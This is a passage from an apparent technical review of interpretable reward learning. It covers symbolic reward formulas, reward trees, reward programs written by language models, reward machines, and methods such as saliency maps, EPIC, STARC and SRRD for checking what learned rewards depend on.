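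| Ant | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The adversarial methods used 609 parameters for each reward, so a much smaller formula did at least as well with this amount of data. For the half-cheetah, the formula has twelve terms:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The true reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort. In the formula, forward speed (s₈) has the largest coefficient, 1.59. Baimukashev and colleagues tested whether this term encourages forward movement by changing its coefficient and retraining the robot. The robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17 when they doubled the coefficient and fell to 0.09 when they halved it. Across the 150 expert runs, the return under the formula correlated with the true return at 0.78.

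Other parts are harder to interpret. Baimukashev and colleagues read the negative coefficients on s₂ and s₁₆ as a penalty on joint movement, corresponding to the true penalty on effort. But these variables appear only in products, and the method rescales every variable to have an average of zero, so each can be positive or negative. The term −0.38s₂s₆ is a penalty when s₂ and s₆ have the same sign and a bonus when they have opposite signs. A penalty on the size of s₂ would need a term such as −s₂². Baimukashev and colleagues don't interpret 1.03s₁₀²s₅, although its coefficient is one of the largest. The reward has only twelve terms, but a reader can't summarise them as a list of things the robot seeks and avoids.

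The ranking can also select variables that the agent doesn't care about. If 80% of the recorded runs take place in daylight, daylight runs are more probable than dark ones, so daylight could rank highly even though the agent can't influence it. Fitting the weights afterwards wouldn't reliably remove it.

### Reward trees

A reward tree sorts each state by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives one reward to all the states that reach the same end point, or leaf. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such trees from comparisons between pairs of runs rather than from demonstrations. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, improved the procedure, which now has four steps:

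1. Give each run a score, so that runs people prefer more often score higher.
2. Divide each run's score equally among its steps, and set the reward of each leaf to the average for the steps that reach it.
3. Grow the tree by trying every leaf, variable and threshold, and adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. Remove questions that contribute too little to justify a larger tree.

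The equal division in step 2 is simple and robust, but it gives credit to everything that happens during a good run. Suppose a person prefers run A, in which the agent holds the key for nine of ten steps and the chest is open for eight, to run B, in which the agent waits for ten steps. If their scores are 10 and 0, a tree with one question could take either of these forms:

| Question | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Return of A | Return of B |
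|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chest open? | 1.00 | 0.17 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| Is the key in hand? | 1.00 | 0.09 | 9.09 | 0.91 |

Both trees predict the comparison correctly and are equally easy to read. To distinguish them, the person could compare A with a third run in which the agent takes the key at the same time as in A but leaves the chest shut. The tree that splits on the key gives these two runs the same return, so it can't explain a preference for A.

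Bewley and Lecue found this kind of error in a tree learned from real people's answers. They collected about 600 comparisons on each of several tasks from 62 participants. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal, but the trained car sometimes didn't try. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, for some positions in that corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal.

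The cause was the runs that people had compared. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and most successful runs went straight along the corridor. People preferred those runs, and the tree gave part of the credit to the corridor. Anyone who knew the task could see from the tree that this was wrong.

Trees can also be accurate when the runs contain the necessary contrasts. In a maze where food occupied the region with both coordinates at least 8, one tree placed the boundaries at 7.95 and 8.06. In this test, the learner generated new runs throughout training, and a program compared them using the true reward.

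### A tree for flying an aircraft

Bewley and colleagues tested the improved method on three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 comparisons of 200 runs in each. They measured the loss in performance as a share of the gap between an agent using the true reward and one acting at random. The median loss was:

| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an aircraft in a straight line | 0% | 12% |
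| Chase a turning aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5% |

A negative loss means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to optimise. The trees did somewhat worse than the networks, but had only about 20 leaves. The gap was largest on the task with the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of three features. A tree has to approximate a linear function with a series of steps, so a list of three weights would have been shorter and more accurate. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

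Since they had written the true rewards, they could check a tree's account variable by variable. They examined the best-performing tree for the chase, which had 17 leaves:

| True reward | What the tree contained |
|---|---|
| Large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50 | A question at altitude 50, with low rewards below it |
| Stay at a distance of 20 | Questions about distance, but none below 43.3 |
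| Keep the other aircraft in view | Higher rewards when it was closer to the line of sight |
| No direct effect of closing speed | A penalty for moving away from the other aircraft |

A reader of this tree would correctly learn that flying low is bad, but couldn't find the ideal distance. The reader might also conclude that moving away is bad in itself, when it matters only because it changes the distance. Despite these errors, an agent trained with the tree did slightly better than one trained with the true reward.

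One leaf gave a high reward to a state in which the aircraft was very far from its target. Bewley and colleagues traced this to a single step in a run that had otherwise gone well. A practical advantage of trees is that a reader can trace any reward back to the runs and comparisons that produced it.

The trees could choose among 30 variables, such as altitude, distance and line-of-sight error. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) defined these with the help of engineers, and the list contained every variable in the true rewards. The tests therefore show how well the method selects variables from a good list, but not what happens when an important variable is missing.

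### The cart and the pole

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use a tree that can be trained like a neural network. Each question in the tree computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability of going left. Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the reward, so training can improve the whole tree gradually.

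Kalra and Brown tried the method on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart along a track to balance a pole. The true reward, which they hid from the learner, was 1 for each step on which the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They recorded runs of 200 steps in which the cart moved at random, and a program compared pairs of runs using the true reward. They then trained a tree with three questions and four leaves on these comparisons.

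The tree had only two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could plot each question as a map. The maps showed that the tree gave high rewards when the pole was nearly upright. No question captured the limits on the cart's position.

They then trained agents using the tree and using a neural network trained on the same comparisons. The agents started either near the centre of the track or near its edge, between 2.35 and 2.45 units out. These are their average scores under the true reward, out of 200:

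| Reward used to train the agent | Ordinary starts | Starts near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, averaging over all leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, using only the most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

An agent that balances the pole rarely reaches the edge from ordinary starts, so the missing limit makes no difference there. Near the edge, an agent trained on either learned reward balances the pole but doesn't stay within the limits. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because the problem doesn't show up in the scores from ordinary starts.

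The error came from the data. When the cart moves at random, the pole falls long before the cart gets far from the centre. Once the pole has fallen, the true reward is 0 wherever the cart is, so the cart's position almost never affects which run is better. More such runs would have helped little, but runs that start near the edge would have included cases where the position does matter.

The network had the same fault, but to find it Kalra and Brown had to train an agent and test it from unusual starting points. They could see the tree's fault before training an agent. This was an easy case, though, because there were only two inputs and they knew that position should matter. Someone who didn't know the true reward could have read the same tree and concluded that only the pole's angle matters.

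The questions would also be harder to read with more inputs. With twenty variables, each question would have twenty weights and a constant. Bewley and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one variable per question in their trees, but they give up the simpler training method.

### Soft rewards train better and hard rewards read better

Kalra and Brown's tree assigns probabilities to its leaves, so it can produce either a soft reward, which averages over all the leaves, or a hard reward, which comes only from the most probable leaf.

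Suppose the top question sends a state left with probability 0.6, the question on the left does so with probability 0.7, and the one on the right with probability 0.2. From left to right, the leaves have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The soft reward is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74, which depends on all three questions. The most probable leaf is the first, with probability 0.42, so the hard reward is 1. Two answers, "left" and "left", explain the hard reward.

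The soft reward changes gradually as the state changes, which tells an agent whether it is getting closer to something good. The hard reward stays constant and then jumps. Kalra and Brown compared them on grids of handwritten digits and on two Atari video games:

| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with digits 0–3, share of best return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
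| Grid with digits 0–9, share of best return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout, typical score | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, typical score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

For the video games, "typical" means the average of the middle half of the scores, and each figure is for the better of two versions of the tree. Soft rewards didn't always do better, as the hard tree scored slightly higher in Breakout with one version (16.6 against 12.8). But the best results came from soft rewards, which can't be traced to a short list of answers. Kalra and Brown found even the tree for digits 0–9, which had up to 15 questions, hard to interpret.

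The Atari trees took images as input, so nobody had to supply a list of variables, but Kalra and Brown had to work out what each question meant by looking at the screens it sent most confidently to the left and right. In Breakout, where the player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree seemed to reward screens with many missing bricks rather than the moment of hitting one. In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward for screens with a yellow flash, which appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the Beam Rider trees often hid at one end of the screen and never fired.

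### Rewards written as code

A program can contain formulas, questions and named steps, so it can express almost any reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write reward programs from demonstrations. They first released this work in 2025. Their method resembles selective breeding:

1. Show the language model some expert runs and some random ones, and ask for programs that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.
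2. Score each program by how well it separates the two groups, using the same loss as AIRL.
3. Pick programs at random, favouring those with high scores. Show the model each program's code and some states that it judged wrongly, and ask for a corrected version.
4. Keep the best programs and return to step 2.
5. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add the agent's runs to the non-expert group, and repeat the search.

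The search keeps 20 programs and runs for up to 100 generations. On four simulated robots, it needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. Sapora and colleagues report these average returns for agents trained on each reward:

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
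| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

On every task, GRACE did better than GAIL trained on 10 demonstrations. It was slightly ahead of GAIL trained on 200 demonstrations on three tasks, but behind on the humanoid, which has the most variables. The lead on the walker is small compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 600 for GRACE). Sapora and colleagues don't state how many demonstrations GRACE received on these tasks, so the table doesn't show whether it needs fewer than GAIL. Both language models are well behind today's best, and newer ones might write better programs.

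The evidence on data requirements is clearer for BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid worlds with keys, doors and coloured objects. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. When each method learned one reward for all the tasks, agents trained with GRACE's program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for the true reward.

The language models that GRACE uses may have seen BabyAI's code in their training data, which would have given it an advantage besides its method of search. Sapora and colleagues therefore wrote three new tasks. On two of them, agents almost always failed even with the true reward. On the third, opening the door that matches a key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward and 79% of the time with the true reward.

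The other advantage is that the learner treated only the last state of each demonstration as an example of what the expert wanted. This was reasonable because each task ends when the agent succeeds, and GAIL had the same help. But it assumes that the goal lies at the end of the run, which rules out any reward for what the expert does along the way.

### What the programs say and what they compute

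Sapora and colleagues support their claim of interpretability mainly by printing programs. They also show that the search produced few new functions after about ten generations and started reusing old ones. They didn't test whether readers could use the programs to predict behaviour or find mistakes.

One of the printed programs shows why such a test would be useful. The program for the hopper, a one-legged robot, refers to the state variables only by number. Its comments describe a "bonus" for negative values of variable 0, but the code does the opposite:

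| Value of variable 0 | Effect described in the comments | Effect computed by the code |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | bonus, less a small penalty | −2.5 |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | penalty | −2 |

The mistake is in a line that adds twice the smaller of zero and the variable to the reward. When the variable is negative, this lowers the reward. Someone relying on the comments would get the sign wrong for negative values, and even someone reading the code could easily miss the mistake. Running the program on a few values reveals it at once.

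The programs also mix goals with means. In a task that involves setting a timer on a phone, the program gives 0.2 for having the Timer tab open, up to 0.7 for typing some of the digits correctly and 100 for the exact time. The language model is instructed to find intermediate progress that deserves a reward. This helps an agent learn, but a reader can't assume that the user values everything the program rewards. Anyone who has used a phone knows that opening the Timer tab is only a step towards setting the timer, but the difference between steps and goals wouldn't be obvious for a bee or an unfamiliar machine.

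A program can also separate the two groups of states perfectly and still miss part of the goal. In one BabyAI task, the agent has to open two doors in a particular order, but GRACE often produced a reward that ignored it. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a run with the wrong order to the non-expert examples easily fixes this, but someone has to realise that the order might matter.

### Rewards that depend on history

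An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it can't reward events for happening in a particular order unless the state records what happened earlier. A reward machine adds a small memory. It consists of a few nodes and rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and each move can give a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 as a way for designers to specify tasks.

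The task "first the key, then the chest" needs three nodes:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing done yet | agent takes the key | 1 | 0 |
| 0: nothing done yet | chest opens | 0 | 0 |
| 1: key taken | chest opens | 2 | 1 |
| 2: finished | any | 2 | 0 |

Any event not in the table leaves the machine in its current state. The agent earns 1 if it takes the key and then opens the chest, but nothing if it opens the chest and then takes the key. A reward based only on the current event couldn't distinguish these cases, because "chest opens" is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

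In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the same task is F(key ∧ F chest). F means "at some point from now on" and ∧ means "and", so the formula requires the agent to take the key at some point and the chest to open after that. To also forbid opening the chest early, a designer can add the condition (¬chest) U key, which means "no chest until key". A formula divides runs into successes and failures, while a reward machine can also give different rewards for different events.

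Reward machines can help when a record leaves out a variable. In the grid experiment where the record omitted the key, for example, a machine could track whether the agent has the key by changing node when the agent visits the key's corner. But this would attribute the order of visits to the agent's preferences, when the lock may be what requires it.

In the locked room, a machine that requires "first the key, then the chest" predicts the same behaviour as one that rewards only the chest. Both are easy to read, but they predict different behaviour if a push-button replaces the lock, because only the first still requires the key.

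### Inferring a reward machine

An observer can infer the number of nodes mainly from changes in the agent's behaviour in the same state. Suppose an agent stands on the same square twice, with the same recorded state each time. Before visiting the key's corner it heads towards that corner, and afterwards it heads towards the chest. If its policy depends only on the state and the node, the machine must have been in different nodes. An observer can collect all the pairs of histories that require different nodes, then look for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair end in different nodes.

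In 2025 Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay developed a method of this kind that finds the machine with a solver for logical constraints. They proved that if the observer knows the agent's policy after every possible history up to a sufficient length, the method recovers the true machine, except for differences that the policy can't reveal. This can require a lot of data. With four possible events at each step, there are 1,048,576 histories of length ten, and ten demonstrations cover at most ten of them.

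Those remaining differences can change the meaning of the machine. Together, the state and the node form an ordinary MDP, so potential shaping works here too. Take γ = 0.9 and add a potential of 1 to node 1:

| Event | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each step with the key taken and the chest still shut | 0 | −0.1 |
| Chest opens after the key is taken | 1 | 0 |

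The behaviour is the same, but a reader of the shaped machine would conclude that getting the key is a goal and that the agent opens the chest only to stop a penalty. Shaping changes the rewards written on the arrows but not the nodes or arrows themselves, so the diagram's structure is more trustworthy than its rewards.

Demonstrations give only an estimate of the policy, so an observer has to decide whether two histories really lead to different behaviour. If the agent heads for the chest on 9 of 10 visits to a square after one history and 3 of 10 after another, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction only about 1% of the time. For 3 of 3 visits against 1 of 3, the figure is 20%. An observer who requires strong evidence before adding a node will therefore tend to find too few nodes when data are sparse, and will miss some of the ways the agent's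 behaviour depends on history.

The observer can make these comparisons even if the record contains states but no actions. The dynamics don't depend on earlier history, so if the agent tends to move from the same state to different next states after different histories, it must be choosing differently. The observer still can't distinguish actions with identical effects.

A raw record of states also has no list of events such as "agent takes the key". An event could be any set of states, so the twenty-variable room has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible events. That is too many to distinguish with any amount of data, so a practical method has to restrict the choice, for example to changes in a single variable. This leaves 40 candidates, including "agent takes the key", because each of the twenty variables can switch on or off. In the locked room, the agent always arrives at the key's corner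 just before taking the key, so either event would fit the record equally well as the trigger for node 1.

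## Checking what a learned reward depends on

A neural reward has no short formula or list of questions to read, so finding out which variables matter requires testing it after training. The same tests are useful for readable rewards, such as the hopper program, whose comments were misleading. The tests show what the learned reward depends on, which may differ from what the agent values.

### Changing the inputs

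The simplest test is to change an input and see whether the reward changes. A saliency map does something similar for every input at once by computing ∂R/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the reward R changes with each input xᵢ. These derivatives are the weights if the reward is linear, but otherwise they vary from state to state. Suppose a network computes the reward by multiplying "chest open" by "lamp lit". The derivative for the lamp is 1 when the chest is open and 0 when it is shut, so a reader who checked only states with a shut chest would conclude that the lamp has no effect.

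Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, combined saliency maps with counterfactual inputs, which are situations made up to test a specific guess. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They trained a network on the true reward for each step of an expert's runs, which is much easier than IRL.

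The network's inputs were an image of the grid before each move and another after it. The correct rule needs both, because the agent covers the goal block on reaching it. However, the saliency map showed that the output depended mainly on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a different rule: 0 if a goal block is visible after the move, and 1 otherwise. That rule gives the right answer throughout the expert's runs, so they tested it on images that never occur there:

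| Image after the move | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | negative |

The error did little harm in a new grid with goal blocks in both corners. The network gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 for other steps. Reaching a block was still the best outcome, so an agent trained on this reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

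A similar problem appeared in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. Hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the two agents earned 712 and 1,746 points, respectively.

A saliency map can show that a learned reward depends on something unexpected, but not whether that dependence affects the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the derivatives by 100, yet leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A tiny change in reward can change the optimal policy completely if it swaps the best two outcomes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain the behavior of agents that play Atari games. They found that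 the explanations are often subjective and impossible to disprove, and recommended using the maps to explore agents' behavior rather than to explain it.

Counterfactual inputs can test situations missing from the demonstrations, since a network produces an output for any input. In a large world, it is hard to know which inputs to try. Starting from one state of the twenty-variable room, flipping each variable takes 20 extra inputs and flipping each pair takes another 190, but the results may differ in the other million states. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods don't always reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security.

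### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Potential shaping can make a simple reward look complicated. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to undo this before anyone looks at the reward. They search for the potential Φ that solves

minimise over Φ: cost of r′, where r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cost function is a proxy for how hard the new reward r′ is to read. One version is the average absolute value of r′, which favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps. Another is the average change in r′ from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. Either way, only the shaping changes, so the optimal policies stay the same.

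In one test, the true reward on a 10 × 10 grid was 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. Jenner and Gleave hid this pattern by adding shaping, which was based on the distance to the goal in one case and random in another. Minimizing either cost function recovered something close to the original reward.

The simplest equivalent reward isn't always the true one, though. In the simplified room, where the agent has two options in each situation, the first cost would choose the last column of this table:

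| Situation | Action | True reward | With key bonus | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key, chest shut | pick up key | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No key, chest shut | wait | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Key, chest shut | open chest | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Key, chest shut | wait | 0 | −0.1 | −0.90 |
| Key, chest open | look around | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Key, chest open | wait | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total size | | 2 | 2.9 | 1.71 |

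A reader of the last column would conclude that the agent hates waiting and gets nothing from an open chest. If the agent had four actions in each situation, with only one useful while the chest is shut, the total would be 4 for the true reward and 5.13 for the reward that penalises wasting time. The method would then choose the true reward, so its choice depends on how many useless actions the designer includes.

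The preprocessed reward also depends on which transitions the average covers. If the data contained only the steps of a competent agent, which takes the key at once and then opens the chest, every recorded reward in the last column would be 0, so the preprocessed reward would be blank.

Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. After preprocessing, the grid rewards learned from comparisons were still noisy, and those learned by AIRL were even further from the true reward. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, preprocessing completely removed simple shaping from the true reward but left noise in the learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in learning, since shaping can't explain it.

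### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, as it is in a simulation, an experimenter can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

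C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (average reward overall)

The averages cover all actions and all next states, including impossible ones. In the simplified room, if every next state counts equally, the calculation for picking up the key goes as follows:

| Step | True reward | With key bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up the key | 0 | 0.9 |
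| Add 0.9 × average reward once the agent has the key | 0 | −0.36 |
| Subtract average reward before it has the key | 0 | −0.6 |
| Subtract 0.9 × average reward overall | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| Standard form | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The two rewards also agree on the other transitions. The last step is to compute the correlation ρ between the standard forms, over whichever transitions the experimenter chooses, and convert it to a distance:

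distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It is 0 between the true reward and the version with the key bonus. It is 0.5 between the true reward and a reward that gives 1 for each step with the key in hand and nothing for the chest.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour in the original environment. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward that favours a particular path with one that puts a cliff beside that path. Both lead to the same behaviour if the floor isn't slippery, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. But EPIC can't check whether a reward lists the right variables, because it is designed to treat a reward with the key bonus and one without it as the same.

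The distance also depends on the transitions used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze, including one called Mirage that they designed to escape detection. It matches the true reward almost everywhere but pays even more at a spot far from the goal. They measured distances using random runs, expert runs and a mixture of the two, and trained new agents on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better:

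| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance correctly predicted good behaviour, even in the altered maze. Mirage looked nearly perfect on both random and expert runs because neither often reached the spot where it was wrong. Demonstrations of competent behaviour are like the expert runs, so they are a poor basis for this test.

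Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version works in three steps:

1. Replace the reward for each action with the action's advantage for an agent that acts at random, meaning how much more return it leads to than that agent's average action.
2. Divide all the advantages by their overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
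3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two resulting lists.

The first step removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between possible outcomes of an action. EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, and that a large distance guarantees that the loss is substantial for some choice of policies. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random MDPs, this version correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

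Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the dynamics, so anyone studying transfer has to measure it in the new environment. Estimates from samples can also be inaccurate. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version was about 0.9, although the correct value is 0. The estimates still ranked the five rewards correctly, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.7.

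### When most transitions are missing

EPIC's averages cover every possible pair of states, but a record of behaviour contains very few of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which uses the dynamics to concentrate on more realistic transitions.

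An experimenter who has only a sample of rewards may have no values for the missing transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows how this distorts EPIC. The usual estimate adds up the sampled rewards but divides by the number of transitions expected, which in effect treats the missing rewards as zeros.

In the simplified room, the agent can make only five of the nine transitions between situations. For example, it can't go straight from having no key to having an open chest. If we average over only the five possible transitions, the average reward before the agent has the key is 0.3 with the key bonus, when it should be 0.6. Errors like this raise the estimated distance between the true reward and the equivalent reward with the key bonus from 0 to 0.33.

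In an eight-state example from Nyanhongo and colleagues, every transition has a reward of 1 plus random shaping. The standard form of one transition should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with all the transitions, 2.84 with about a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing, which is far larger than the underlying reward of 1.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the states that actually follow each state in the sample. This alone would leave some shaping, because different states have different successors. SRRD therefore adds four more averages, from one step further ahead, whose shaping terms cancel what is left. The cancellation is exact if all the required rewards are available and otherwise approximate.

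On a 20 × 20 grid, SRRD's estimates of the distance between equivalent rewards approached zero with fewer transitions than EPIC's or DARD's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, however many runs it included. In that setting, EPIC did little better than a direct comparison that ignored shaping, while SRRD still worked well.

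Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a set of runs, by comparing rewards fitted to those runs. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD's accuracy was significantly higher than EPIC's in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. The gains were often small. For example, on hospital records with rewards learned by AIRL, SRRD was 63.3% accurate and EPIC 60.7%.

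SRRD corrects the calculation but still depends on which transitions were sampled. If two rewards differ only on a transition that isn't in the sample, as with Mirage's distant spot, no distance computed from the sample can detect the difference.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong variables

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a learned reward on data held back from training, a common check for learned models, can be misleading. They trained neural networks on comparisons between runs of simulated robots. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error. The inputs included every variable the true reward needed, along with many irrelevant ones, such as joint angles, the orientation of the tool and the position of the person's head.

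Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons, which were all the possible pairs among 324 runs. Tien and colleagues tested it on new pairs of the same kind and then trained an agent on its reward:

| Task | Irrelevant inputs | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 8 of 13 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
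| Feed a person with a spoon | 21 of 40 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 23 of 42 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The problem was the learned rewards, not the agents' training. On the reaching task, for example, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. It received a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while an agent that reached the target properly received 3.4.

A saliency map helped explain the spinning. The learned reward increased slightly with joint speed, because speed and success were weakly correlated in the training runs. At the speeds in those runs, the effect was too small to make the predictions much worse. The new agent spun much faster than in any training run, so the small effect added up to a large return. Performance on this task improved steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs.

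Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant variable, the spoon's position. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward increased as the spoon moved in that direction rather than as it got closer to the mouth. The reward was highest when the spoon was behind the person's head. A list of relevant variables would not reveal this error, because it would correctly include the spoon's position. The saliency map revealed it because the derivative stayed positive when it should have changed sign at the mouth. A reader could also have found the error by testing a made-up state with the spoon behind the head.

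Missing variables caused a different failure. When the learner could observe all the relevant variables, feeding succeeded 97% of the time. When it couldn't observe the food, it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell to 4%. Watching the agent would reveal this problem, but inspecting the inputs wouldn't show which variable was missing.

For the scratching task, the inputs contained all the information needed to recognise a scratch, but the network had to combine several variables to do so. More data and larger networks didn't solve this. Adding a ready-made input for "scratched" greatly improved performance.

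Tien and colleagues also measured EPIC distances. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the newly trained agents visited (0.707 against 0.598). The experimenter needs the second kind of data to catch the error, but can collect it only after training an agent on the faulty reward. The CartPole tree that ignored the edges of the track had the same kind of fault.

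On the half-cheetah, however, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets were roughly correct. A follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), treats the failures above as learning from accidental correlations and compares them to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

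### Testing what people understand

Even an accurate explanation of a reward helps only if people understand it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its model of their preferences is incomplete. Their *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity, measuring both their effectiveness and the mental workload they impose. The study covers linear rewards, so it does not show how well people would understand a neural reward.

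Explanations can help less than their designers hope. In one experiment, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game and then described how they thought it made decisions. Each person saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars also describe value rather than reward, so a person could understand them without knowing what the agent is rewarded for.

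*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a learned reward with pairs of runs that show how the reward changes when part of a run changes. The method works for any form of reward. It was tested on a model standing in for a person, and training on the explanations brought the model's predictions for new runs closer to the learned reward. The explanations therefore contain useful information, but people may not extract it as well as a model can.

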